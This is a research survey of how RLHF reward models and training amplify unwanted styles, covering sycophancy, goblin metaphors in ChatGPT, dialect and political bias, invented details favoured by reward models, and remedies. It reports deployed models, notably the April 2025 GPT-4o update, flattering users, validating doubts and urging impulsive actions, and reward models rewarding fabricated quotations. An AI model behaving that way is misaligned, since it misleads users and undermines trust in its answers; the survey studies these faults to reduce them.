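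The harder requirement is a reliable detector of the trait. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing reply in ten, the original rate of agreement is 20% and βΔ = 2. Training would raise the rate to 65% without the penalty and to 29% with it, but with the penalty, undetected agreement would grow from 10% to 45% of all agreement. A detector might easily recognise "Yes, you're right" but miss a reply that agrees by leaving out the contrary evidence, so training would shift the policy towards the subtler kind. The paper proves its result for an accurate detector and leaves experimental testing to others, though it cites work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

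### The base model's starting odds

A habit of the base model can survive, or grow, even when the reward model is perfectly accurate. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the KL penalty ties the policy to the base model, whose preferences nobody has yet corrected. When the penalty's weight, β, is 1, the trained policy's odds of writing reply A instead of reply B are the base model's odds times the raters' odds of preferring A to B.

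Suppose the base model writes A 90% of the time. If 60% of raters prefer A, the trained policy writes it 93% of the time. If 60% prefer B, the policy still writes A 86% of the time. Raising β to 10 with those same raters makes it write B 86% of the time, which overstates their preference. A β of about 6.4 would reproduce the 60% split on this prompt, but not on prompts where the base model started from different odds. With no penalty, the policy would always write whichever output the majority preferred, even if the majority was only 51%.

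In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, a reply that many raters like stays out of the output because the base model practically never wrote it. They sampled pairs of replies from models built on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B (another open model from Meta) and found that the base model often gave nearly all of the pair's combined probability to one reply, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures in the same mathematical family doesn't help, because they also use the base model as the reference.

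Length may explain much of that imbalance, as they suggest. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so 20 extra tokens at 50% each make it about a million times less likely. But this also means the measurement exaggerates the problem for styles. There are far more ways to word a long courteous answer than a short rude one, so the base model could write courteous answers often even if each particular wording is very improbable.

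Their alternative, preference matching, rewards the policy for varied output instead of penalising distance from the base model. In theory, the policy then gives each reply a probability proportional to exp(r), which reproduces the raters' split exactly. In practice, OPT-1.3B began to write gibberish, because meaningless strings of tokens vastly outnumber sensible replies. A modified version keeps the KL penalty for replies to which the base model assigns low probability. It brought the models 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard training did.

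Matching the split in raters' preferences is a sensible goal when they disagree about coffee and tea, the paper's example, but less so when they disagree about hostility. If a quarter of raters like sneering replies, a policy that matched that split would still give sneering replies to the three quarters who don't.

### Raters' liking for typical text

The reward can also favour the base model's habits directly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people like text that is familiar and easy to read, and that a language model's probabilities are a fair measure of how familiar a text is. They write the reward as

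r = usefulness + α × log base(y | x),

where α is the strength of what they call typicality bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

trained ∝ base × exp(β × usefulness + αβ × log base) = base^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × usefulness).

The base model's probability now has an exponent greater than one, which widens any lead a reply already has but leaves an even split unchanged. If two replies are equally useful and the base model splits 80% to 20% between them, an exponent of 2 changes the split to 94% to 6%, and an exponent of 3 changes it to 98% to 2%.

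To test whether the bias exists, the researchers took 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both replies in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful, and α came out at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality raised the odds of a higher rating by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47, enough to turn an even contest into one of about 59% to 41%. (These values of α can't go straight into the formula above, because the team fitted them to the average probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole reply.)

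In four more datasets, the preferred reply was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because the researchers couldn't match those replies on correctness, and the labels in one dataset came from GPT-4 rather than people. Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct replies can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more typical and more helpful.

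Typicality bias seems more likely to cause cliché than hostility. The measurements used general language models trained on a very wide range of text, so "typical" there means roughly what readers are used to. A base model's unusually hostile style is typical only of that model, so a preference for familiar text would probably count against it. The bias is more likely to favor conventional politeness and safe, predictable opinions.

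The rarer replies can survive training. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked trained models for five replies with their probabilities instead of one reply, the variety of creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Fine-tuning also doesn't always make a model less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be more varied than the text they are meant to imitate, depending on the model and dataset, but that effects such as typicality bias persist as the amount of preference data grows.

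### Rewarding only the right answer

Automatic checks that reward correct answers and ignore their style would not necessarily avoid this problem. In the ideal formula, two replies with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the base model, so the ratio of sneering to courteous correct answers would stay the same, which is already a concern if the base model usually sneers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) argues more generally that, with a weak penalty and equal rewards, training's target distribution tends to be narrow, so better optimisation wouldn't prevent the narrowing.

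Real training can go further and nearly eliminate the less favoured style. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch so that they knew exactly what text the models were trained on. That text included worked solutions to mathematics problems from up to three sources, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary prose. The team then ran PPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

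The models settled on a single format, usually during the first pass through the problems. One model with 150 million parameters initially used the OpenMathInstruct1 format in 62% of its answers and TinyGSM's in 28%, but soon used TinyGSM's almost exclusively. This was an improvement, because its TinyGSM answers were more often correct.

In another run, the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the original training text. The model started with a similar mix of formats, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but the OpenMathInstruct1 format took over and overall accuracy fell. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of reinforcement learning, and say that in most runs the more accurate format won. The format also depended on model size, as models with a billion parameters tended to answer in prose while the small ones answered in code.

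The covariance result explains why a more accurate format should become more common, but not why it should take over. Suppose one format makes up 30% of answers and is right 40% of the time, and the other makes up 70% and is right 20% of the time. The first format then supplies 46% of the correct answers, so the ideal policy would use it in no more than 46% of its answers, however large β is. The second run shifted towards the less accurate format, which the ideal policy would never do. PPO repeatedly samples from its own latest policy, so an early lead may reinforce itself. The formula leaves this out because it goes straight from the base model to the optimum.

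A stronger KL penalty kept some answers in prose and had little effect on accuracy. Small habits of style also converged. A model trained only on TinyGSM began with a mixture of quotation marks around the comments in its code and ended with one kind, which can't have affected whether its answers were right.

The experiment used small models solving school mathematics, and the style that spread was a code format rather than a tone of voice. Still, it shows that training can spread a style even when the reward doesn't favour it. A base model that reasons better in its sneering answers, or happens to use them more at the wrong point in training, could become more hostile under a reward that measures only correctness.

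### When the trained policy writes the next pool

Iterative RLHF repeats the whole cycle on the trained policy's own replies, so those replies influence what the next reward model learns. The standard procedure ignores that influence when it updates the policy. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining And Preventing Alignment Collapse In Iterative RLHF* that this can lead to what they call alignment collapse.

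If each round starts from the previous policy and adds the same βΔ = 1, a trait that began at 20% reaches 40%, 65% and 83% after one, two and three rounds. But in the engineered experiment with the word "AI", where each round restarted from the initial policy, the bias eventually shrank as more pairs came to share it.

Once the policy has adopted a trait, the trait becomes harder to remove because fewer pairs contain one reply with it and one without. When 20% of replies have the trait, 32% of random pairs are mixed in this way. That share falls to 28% when 83% of replies have the trait and to 6% when 97% do, so raters who have come to dislike the trait get few chances to choose a reply without it over one with it.

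## Which unwanted styles have been found in reward models and deployed chatbots?

When a developer reuses a model's replies as training data, a habit can spread beyond the setting where it was first rewarded. OpenAI described one such case in April 2026 and traced the habit to a particular reward. Researchers have measured most other unwanted styles without establishing whether the styles came from the raters, the base model, the reward model or the training loop.

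### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of tracing a deployed chatbot's style to its source. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. Staff were already checking the new model's verbal tics because users had complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked them to include the word. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this very alarming.

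The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4. This time, staff noticed that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its hidden instructions were to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

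Playful instructions could explain some of that. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI took replies that its models had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. (This figure counts datasets and gives no indication of how large the preference was.)

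OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. Training had apparently made the words more likely in general, although it was supposed to do so in only one personality.

The habit could also spread through training data, because OpenAI fine-tunes new models partly on replies from existing ones. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A model that learns to imitate such replies already has the habit when reinforcement learning starts, and its own replies may then become training examples for the next model.

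OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 used the words less. But GPT-5.5, which was already in training, used them more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

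There is strong evidence that the Nerdy reward encouraged mentions of goblins, but the effect of the reused replies is less clear. GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward, the reused replies or both could have led the model to mention goblins. OpenAI doesn't report a training run that removed only one of them. It also hasn't said how it built the reward. Raters may have enjoyed the creatures if the reward came from comparisons, or a language model prompted to give the reward may have treated goblins as a sign of nerdiness.

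The style was harmless, and the reward was meant for only one optional personality. Bluntness rewarded in such a personality could presumably spread in the same way to users who had not asked for it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI withdrew an update because of a harmful style. It finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. By 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong, so they changed the model's standing instructions. They began restoring the previous version the next day.

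OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to the later report, the update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback sometimes favoured agreeable replies.

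A new reward can have this effect even if the old one doesn't change. Suppose the primary reward scores flattering replies 1 point lower than frank ones, and the thumbs reward scores them 2 points higher. If the developer gives the primary reward 80% of the weight, the combined score is 0.4 lower for flattery, but at 60% it is 0.2 higher. With an optimisation strength of 5, a policy that flatters in 20% of its replies would drop to 3% under the first weighting and rise to 40% under the second.

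OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but this was weak reassurance because such trials partly rely on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

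In this case, OpenAI attributes the style mainly to the raters, who were ordinary users, and to the weight it gave their votes. These users were judging answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces more sycophancy. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements that separate the effects of the changes. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes also differ from rankings, since a user normally votes on one reply without seeing an alternative.

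### Lower scores for African American English

Reward models can disadvantage people because of the way they write. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English. They took comparison pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and converted the prompts and replies into the dialect using rules that its speakers had checked. All 17 models became less accurate at picking the better reply, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

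Some of the new mistakes concerned safety. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but preferred a reply that supplied a number when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

Mire and colleagues also compared reward models' scores for the same text in the two dialects. All the models scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They did so even when the prompt was in African American English, so this preference would push a policy to answer such users in mainstream English. However, the conversion rules can produce what look like spelling mistakes (in one published example, "upload" became "uploat"), and a reward model might penalise those in any dialect. On pairs written by people, six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English and two had no clear preference.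 This test is also limited, because the texts came largely from social media and had no prompts.

It is unclear whether a chatbot should reply in the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English trusted a chatbot less when it used the dialect than when it used standard English. The loss of accuracy is easier to call a harm, because it means worse judgments about what these users would find helpful or safe.

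The researchers suspect that the cause is partly a shortage of African American English in preference datasets. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, examined every stage of training and concluded that there is no single cause. Some of the disparity exists before preference training. In nine language models that had not reached that stage, the average token in the dialect had a probability about 43% lower than in the standard version of the same text.

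Elle had ten reward models score the correct answer to reasoning problems, each written in both standard English and African American English. On average, they scored the answer higher after standard English when the problem involved algorithms, and higher after African American English when it involved logic or planning. All these differences were small. Among reward models from the Allen Institute for AI, the one built on the original 8B Llama model favoured standard English, while starting from the instruction-tuned version produced the opposite preference. These results rule out a simple inherited dislike of African American English, but Elle trained no models and so couldn't determine when in training each difference arises.

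### Whose opinions score highest?

An earlier study, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), compared seven reward models with people who had answered American opinion surveys. Each reward model scored every possible answer to 493 multiple-choice questions. Elle turned the scores into probabilities with the exponential formula used in the Bradley-Terry model, then measured how closely these probabilities matched the answers from 60 demographic groups.

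The quality of the match depended mostly on the reward model. But the order of groups from best to worst matched was similar across the seven reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the poorest matches.

This method makes it hard to tell whether a reward model favors a group's opinions or barely distinguishes between answers. A reward model that gives every answer nearly the same score produces nearly equal probabilities, which will resemble the responses of any evenly divided group. That could account for some of the agreement between the reward models.

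One test for stereotypes describes a person, such as an Arab man, and offers three continuations: a stereotype (he is probably a terrorist), its opposite (he is a pacifist) and nonsense. UltraRM, one of the stronger reward models, preferred the stereotype across all the demographic groups in the test, while several others showed no consistent preference. Adding a description of a particular group to the prompt barely changed how closely the reward models' preferences matched that group's opinions. Elle collected most of the data in 2024 and didn't investigate whether the stereotypes came from the comparisons used to train the reward models or from the language models they were built on.

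### Political slant from questions about facts

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, came closer to identifying a source because they controlled the reward models' training data. They first tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair contained a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, and all three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

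Ordinary preference data mixes many goals, so the team next trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, and four datasets, which covered science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple facts written by language models. The reward models favoured the left-leaning statements in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the larger models usually favoured them more strongly.

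The team checked two possible explanations for the left-leaning slant. The first was political material in the datasets, but there was very little of it (about 2% in one dataset and under 1% in the others), and the slant appeared even after the team removed it. The second was that false statements and right-leaning ones share some superficial feature, such as the word "not". If so, a simple model given only short sequences of words should also have leaned left. It did on the facts written by language models but showed no clear pattern on the other three datasets.

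If a reward model is trained on almost no political content, its political preferences must come from somewhere else, and the language model's earlier training is an obvious candidate. Fulay and colleagues raise this possibility but leave the origin open. Some left-leaning statements, such as those on climate change, may also contain more established facts. But this can't fully explain the preferences, because the reward models trained on truthfulness leaned furthest left on labour unions and scored right-leaning statements higher on taxes and the death penalty. GPT-3.5 may also have written more convincing statements for one side. The experiment would have shown more about the base model's influence if the team had built reward models from several unrelated language models and trained them on the same facts, or checked which statements Pythia already assigned higher probability.

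### Searching for biases automatically

The studies above looked for biases that the researchers already suspected. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used a language model to suggest possible biases. It read replies with their scores and proposed features that might raise the scores. Other language models then rewrote replies to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model scored replies with it higher but Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the judge, preferred replies without it. The procedure kept the most promising suggestions, generated variations on them and repeated the test.

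The target was an eight-billion-parameter Skywork model, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates, 10 of which were confirmed on new prompts. The strangest finding was that the reward model often gave higher scores to replies with three spaces between words. The search found this by accident, after a typo in one sampled reply led to the suggestion that the model rewarded spelling mistakes. In fact, it penalized them, and it penalized repeated words, the next suggestion, even more. The search then arrived at extra spaces.

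A more worrying bias appeared in answers to questions about plausible events that never happened. The search found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with invented quotations from officials, so the researchers tested invented details in general. Adding them raised the score by about 2.5 points on average, while Claude chose the version with invented details only 16% of the time.

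Wang and colleagues point out that a policy may never learn some of these biases, because it would rarely produce the text that earns the extra reward. This probably applies to triple spaces. But language models readily invent details without encouragement, so a policy could more easily learn that bias.

The researchers also planted known biases in a reward model to see whether the first step of the search would suggest them. This step worked best when a fair share of the sampled replies had the feature and a fair share did not. A hostile tone common to every reply would therefore be hard to find this way, just as it is hard to learn about from comparisons. Later rounds can introduce features missing from the original replies, but only if a variation happens to lead to them.

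The search did not trace any of these biases to a source. *One Bias After Another* reports that five strong reward models still favoured sycophantic and overconfident replies, and that the order of the answers could affect their judgments.

### How little data it takes to create a preference

A few comparisons can be enough to give a reward model a new preference. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with a dataset of about 72,000 pairs and removed those that contained the format they were studying, either lists or bold text. They then added a few pairs in which the replies differed only in format and the formatted one was always ranked higher. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version in 200 matched test pairs.

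| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers lists | Prefers bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

The first addition was about 100 pairs at most, and it was enough to turn indifference to lists into a clear preference. The rest of the data did little or nothing to counteract these pairs, as with the small share of biased pairs in the experiment with the word "AI". Similarly, if the replies in a dataset are almost equally hostile, a few pairs in which the ruder reply happened to win could teach the reward model to prefer rudeness.

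A reward model trained on comparisons that contained no bold text still preferred bold text in 57.5% of test pairs. It may have inherited this preference from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model it was built from, which already uses a lot of bold text. With only 200 test pairs, the result is barely distinguishable from chance.

Zhang and colleagues then used these reward models to label replies from the same Llama model and trained it on the labels with DPO. This made Llama use more bold text and lists, even when the labels came from the reward model trained on examples with neither. That reward model may have inherited a slight preference for these formats, or Llama's better answers may have tended to be more heavily formatted. In further tests with a starting model that used less formatting, PPO and repeated rounds of DPO on fresh replies amplified the formats more than a single round of DPO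 did.

Human and automated raters also contribute to format bias, but their preferences differ. In a large set of LMArena votes, people tended to choose replies with bold text and lists. In another dataset, GPT-4 preferred both more strongly and also favoured emojis and links, which the human voters did not. Replacing human raters with a judge model may therefore remove some biases and introduce others.

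### When preference training helps

Preference training does not always make an existing fault worse. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained four small language models, three Pythia and one Llama, on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH dataset. They first trained the models to imitate the chosen replies, then applied either PPO or DPO, and tested the models before training and after each step.

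On a test of everyday ethics, training reduced the models' error rate by 31% on average. The researchers described 983 morally wrong actions and asked the models whether each was against human morality. The models wrongly answered "no" 56.8% of the time before training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO.

Toxicity rose slightly when the models were trained to imitate the chosen replies, and PPO or DPO then brought it back to about where it began. The researchers measured it by giving the models sentence openings that tend to attract offensive continuations and recording the most toxic of five attempts at each.

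The training data may explain this. An automatic detector gave the chosen replies an average toxicity of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the rejected ones. It rated 5.7% of the chosen replies as highly toxic, and 8.6% of the rejected ones. The chosen replies were often milder versions of the rejected ones, as in the invented pool of hostile replies. The models picked up some toxicity by imitating the chosen replies, but learned from the comparisons to prefer less of it. Li and colleagues found no sign that the comparisons had made the models more toxic. But the training data also contained many inoffensive replies, which makes it an easier case than a pool where every reply is hostile.

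The result for stereotypes was much worse. The researchers asked the model whether it agreed with 1,152 prejudiced statements about various groups. Its rate of agreement rose from below 40% to above 80%, an average increase of 150% by the researchers' calculation. Most of the increase came from imitating the chosen replies, before PPO or DPO began. Performance on a truthfulness test also fell by 25%, again mainly because of the imitation step.

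Li and colleagues suggest that the models had become sycophantic, agreeing with whatever the user said. If so, the improvement in ethics may be partly an illusion. Every action in the ethics test was wrong, so the correct answer was always "yes". In the stereotype test, "yes" was always the biased answer. A model that had merely learned to say "yes" more often would therefore do better on the ethics test and worse on the stereotype test. Including some innocent actions in the ethics test would have shown whether the models had learned to tell right from wrong.

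### How often is the base model the source?

None of these cases firmly establishes the base model as the source of a harmful style. OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins to a reward, and GPT-4o's flattery mainly to users' votes. The political slant and the preference for bold text may have come from the underlying language models, but neither experiment tested this by swapping in a different one. Christian and colleagues did compare different base models, but they traced only a relative preference for words like "freedom" over words like "love", which isn't a harmful style.

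Base models may be responsible more often than the lack of known cases suggests, because their role is hard to test. Finding a bias in a reward model requires only its scores, but tracing that bias to the base model requires retraining with a different base model, or with replies from a different author, while keeping everything else the same. Few outsiders can do this for a commercial chatbot. Developers can, but they have little reason to once they have found a reward they can remove.

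## What reduces the risk, and what does it cost?

A reward model can fail to penalize hostility because every reply in its training pool was hostile, because the mildest hostile reply became its target, or because the milder replies were also better written. Developers can change the replies, how they pair them, the finished scores, the task they give raters, or the language model they start from. Most remedies address only one or two of these three causes, and most experiments measured length, flattery or confidence rather than hostility.

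### Adding courteous replies to the pool

Suppose we add one courteous reply, with hostility 0, to the earlier pool with hostility 5, 6, 8 and 9. The rater puts it first, which creates four new pairs. The squared reward function, which peaks at 5, orders all four pairs wrongly. The flat function scores the courteous reply and the reply at 5 equally, so it predicts an even split where the rater always chooses the courteous reply. Only minus s fits all four pairs. A reward model that fits them could still give odd scores between 0 and 5, but it can no longer score the courteous reply below the hostile ones.

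If the milder replies are also clearer, the choice of which courteous reply to add matters. In the earlier example, clarity was 10 minus hostility, and the ranking fixed only the difference between the two weights, a − b = −1. A courteous reply with a clarity of 10 fits the same pattern, so it doesn't show which trait the raters care about, whereas a courteous but clumsy reply (h = 0, q = 3) does. If raters still prefer the clumsy reply to the best hostile one (h = 5, q = 5), then 3b > 5a + 5b, so a must be below −0.29 and every weighting that fits the ranking penalises hostility.

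Polished replies from a stronger model are the easiest courteous replies to get, but they may not separate courtesy from quality. The reward model can also learn to identify which model wrote a reply. In the experiment by Zhang, Milli and colleagues on traditional values, replies from 21 models didn't help, but replies from a single model instructed to vary them did.

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) produced the contrast with pairs of prompts. They added a short description to each prompt, such as "harmless" in one and "harmful" in the other, and had the same model answer both. The reply to the "harmless" prompt automatically counted as chosen. They otherwise kept the prompts as similar as possible so that the replies would differ in little else.

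One alternative to using contrasting prompts is to sample two replies to the same prompt and have a language model pick the better one. In one example from a comparison of the two methods, a user wants to smear somebody. Both replies sampled from the same prompt help with the smear, yet the language model gives one of them a 58% chance of being better. With contrasting prompts, one reply advises against the smear and the other encourages it.

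Reward models trained on the contrasting replies agreed with human harmlessness labels 52.4% of the time when a seven-billion-parameter model wrote the replies, compared with 35.6% for the ordinary method. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 55.9% and 45.7%. GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on contrasting replies for harmlessness in 84.8% of comparisons when the smaller model wrote the replies and 60.3% when the larger one did, so the advantage may shrink further with today's models. The method needs no raters, but the developer has to name the style in advance and rely on the model to follow the instruction. A model told to be rude may also explain things less clearly, and the replies would then differ in clarity as well as rudeness, which would again mix the two.

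A developer who doesn't know what is missing from the pool could choose examples for raters that target the reward model's weak points. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) generated hypothetical behaviour that the reward model was unsure about, that it scored very high or very low, or that was unlike anything in its training data. A user then labelled each step good, neutral or unsafe. In a navigation task with simulated users, the agent trained this way never entered an unsafe state, while agents trained by the methods it was compared with failed 75% of the time.

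For the hostile pool, the high-scoring hypotheticals would be the most useful. If a reward model's score peaked at a hostility of 5, maximising that score would produce a reply at 5, which the rater could label rude. Ranking several such replies against each other wouldn't reveal the problem. But the method also favours realistic hypotheticals, because it adds λ times the log probability of the behaviour to the quantity it maximises. If a hostile language model supplied those probabilities, a large λ would exclude the courteous replies. Reddy and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, navigation and a racing game, not on text.

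### Pairs that isolate one trait

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which they define as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For each trait, they collected 100 questions. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the trait, then rewrote it again to remove the trait. The team compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out. Three people, three chatbots and four reward models trained on the Skywork data judged each pair.

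The reward models' choices differed from the majority human choice on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs about jargon and vagueness. They chose the longer version about 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people. They chose lists 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. They chose the flattering version slightly less often than people, who chose it about 50% of the time, while the chatbots chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

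The imbalances in the Skywork data described earlier could explain some of this, since its raters tended to choose lists and jargon. They explain less about length and vagueness, where the Skywork raters' preferences were close to those of the people in the test.

To repair the reward models, the team fine-tuned them on 500 to 1,000 altered Skywork pairs per trait. Neither reply in these pairs originally had the trait, and GPT-4o added it to the rejected one. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

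| Trait | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. Scores on RewardBench barely changed, so the repair did little harm to general accuracy. For sycophancy, the repair moved the reward models further from people's choices, which is an error only if the models are meant to match the raters' taste for flattery. The team did not train a policy on the repaired reward models.

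The training pairs don't isolate the trait as well as the test pairs do, because the chosen reply was usually better even before the trait was added to the rejected one. Suppose a reward model scores the chosen reply 2 points above the rejected one and wrongly adds 1 point for jargon. Adding jargon to the rejected reply narrows the gap to 1, and the slope of the loss is 0.27. If the pair were instead the same reply with and without jargon, the reward model would wrongly score the jargon version 1 point higher. The slope would then be 0.73, so each pair would correct the reward model nearly three times as strongly.

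Pairs like these directly address the problem when a trait correlates with quality, and they can add variation that the pool lacks. But the method starts from pairs without the trait, and a uniformly hostile pool has none. The developer would instead have to remove the hostility from chosen replies, which requires a writer that can be courteous.

The developer also has to know which trait to look for. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to find candidate traits. From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, it identified six possible biases, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning on data built from such findings improved three reward models' results on two bias tests and largely preserved their general accuracy.

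Successfully repairing the reward model may not be enough if the policy writes well mainly when it is hostile. Hahm and colleagues encountered this problem even with reward models that penalised the unwanted word.

### Correcting a finished reward model

*One Bias After Another* tests a correction that needs no retraining. The study covers five reward models: three recent ones from Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

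To test for length bias, the researchers had reward models choose between a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and a correct one, which was either short or padded. The DeBERTa model was more likely to choose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models were less likely to, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

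Every reward model also scored a wrong answer stated without hedging above the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when only the correct answer was hedged. The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model could answer correctly without a hint. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured replies that agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases. Scores also rose or fell with how typical a reply was of a particular language model. These correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

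The correction removes a direction from the reward model's internal activity. The researchers average the activity for replies with the trait, subtract the average for replies without it, and scale the result to a length of one to get the direction p. For any reply with activity h, the corrected activity is

h − (p · h) × p.

Suppose h is (3, 4), p is (1, 0), and the output layer has weights (2, 1). The correction changes h to (0, 4) and lowers the score from 10 to 4. The score no longer depends on how much of the trait the reply has.

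This worked for length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when the researchers applied all three corrections. When they used the length correction to pick the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. But the right strength varies between reward models. One test measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for stated confidence and its accuracy. At full strength, the correction raised that correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in a Skywork model built on Qwen but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the one built on Llama.

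The method failed for sycophancy because it reduced agreement with users who were right as well as with users who were wrong. Both kinds of agreement seem to involve much the same internal direction, which the method removed. The researchers also consider the preference for particular models' styles too complex for this method. By contrast, *BiasReducer* (2026) edits the output layer according to which traits matter in a given dataset, and reports that policies trained on the edited reward models were less wordy and less sycophantic.

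This kind of correction can work however the reward model acquired the bias, because the examples used to find the direction needn't come from the ranked pool. Insults may well correspond to a simple direction, but condescension is probably harder to separate from ordinary explanation. Removing the direction only stops hostility from affecting the reward, so the trained policy would keep the base model's ratio of rude to polite replies. Reducing that ratio requires a larger penalty than the minimal one described earlier.

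### Combining several reward models

If reward models extrapolate in different ways, averaging several should cancel some of their errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by pretraining language models of the same design five times, changing only the random seed, and building five reward models from each. Within a task and model size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar pairs. But when picking the best of 16 new replies, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time.

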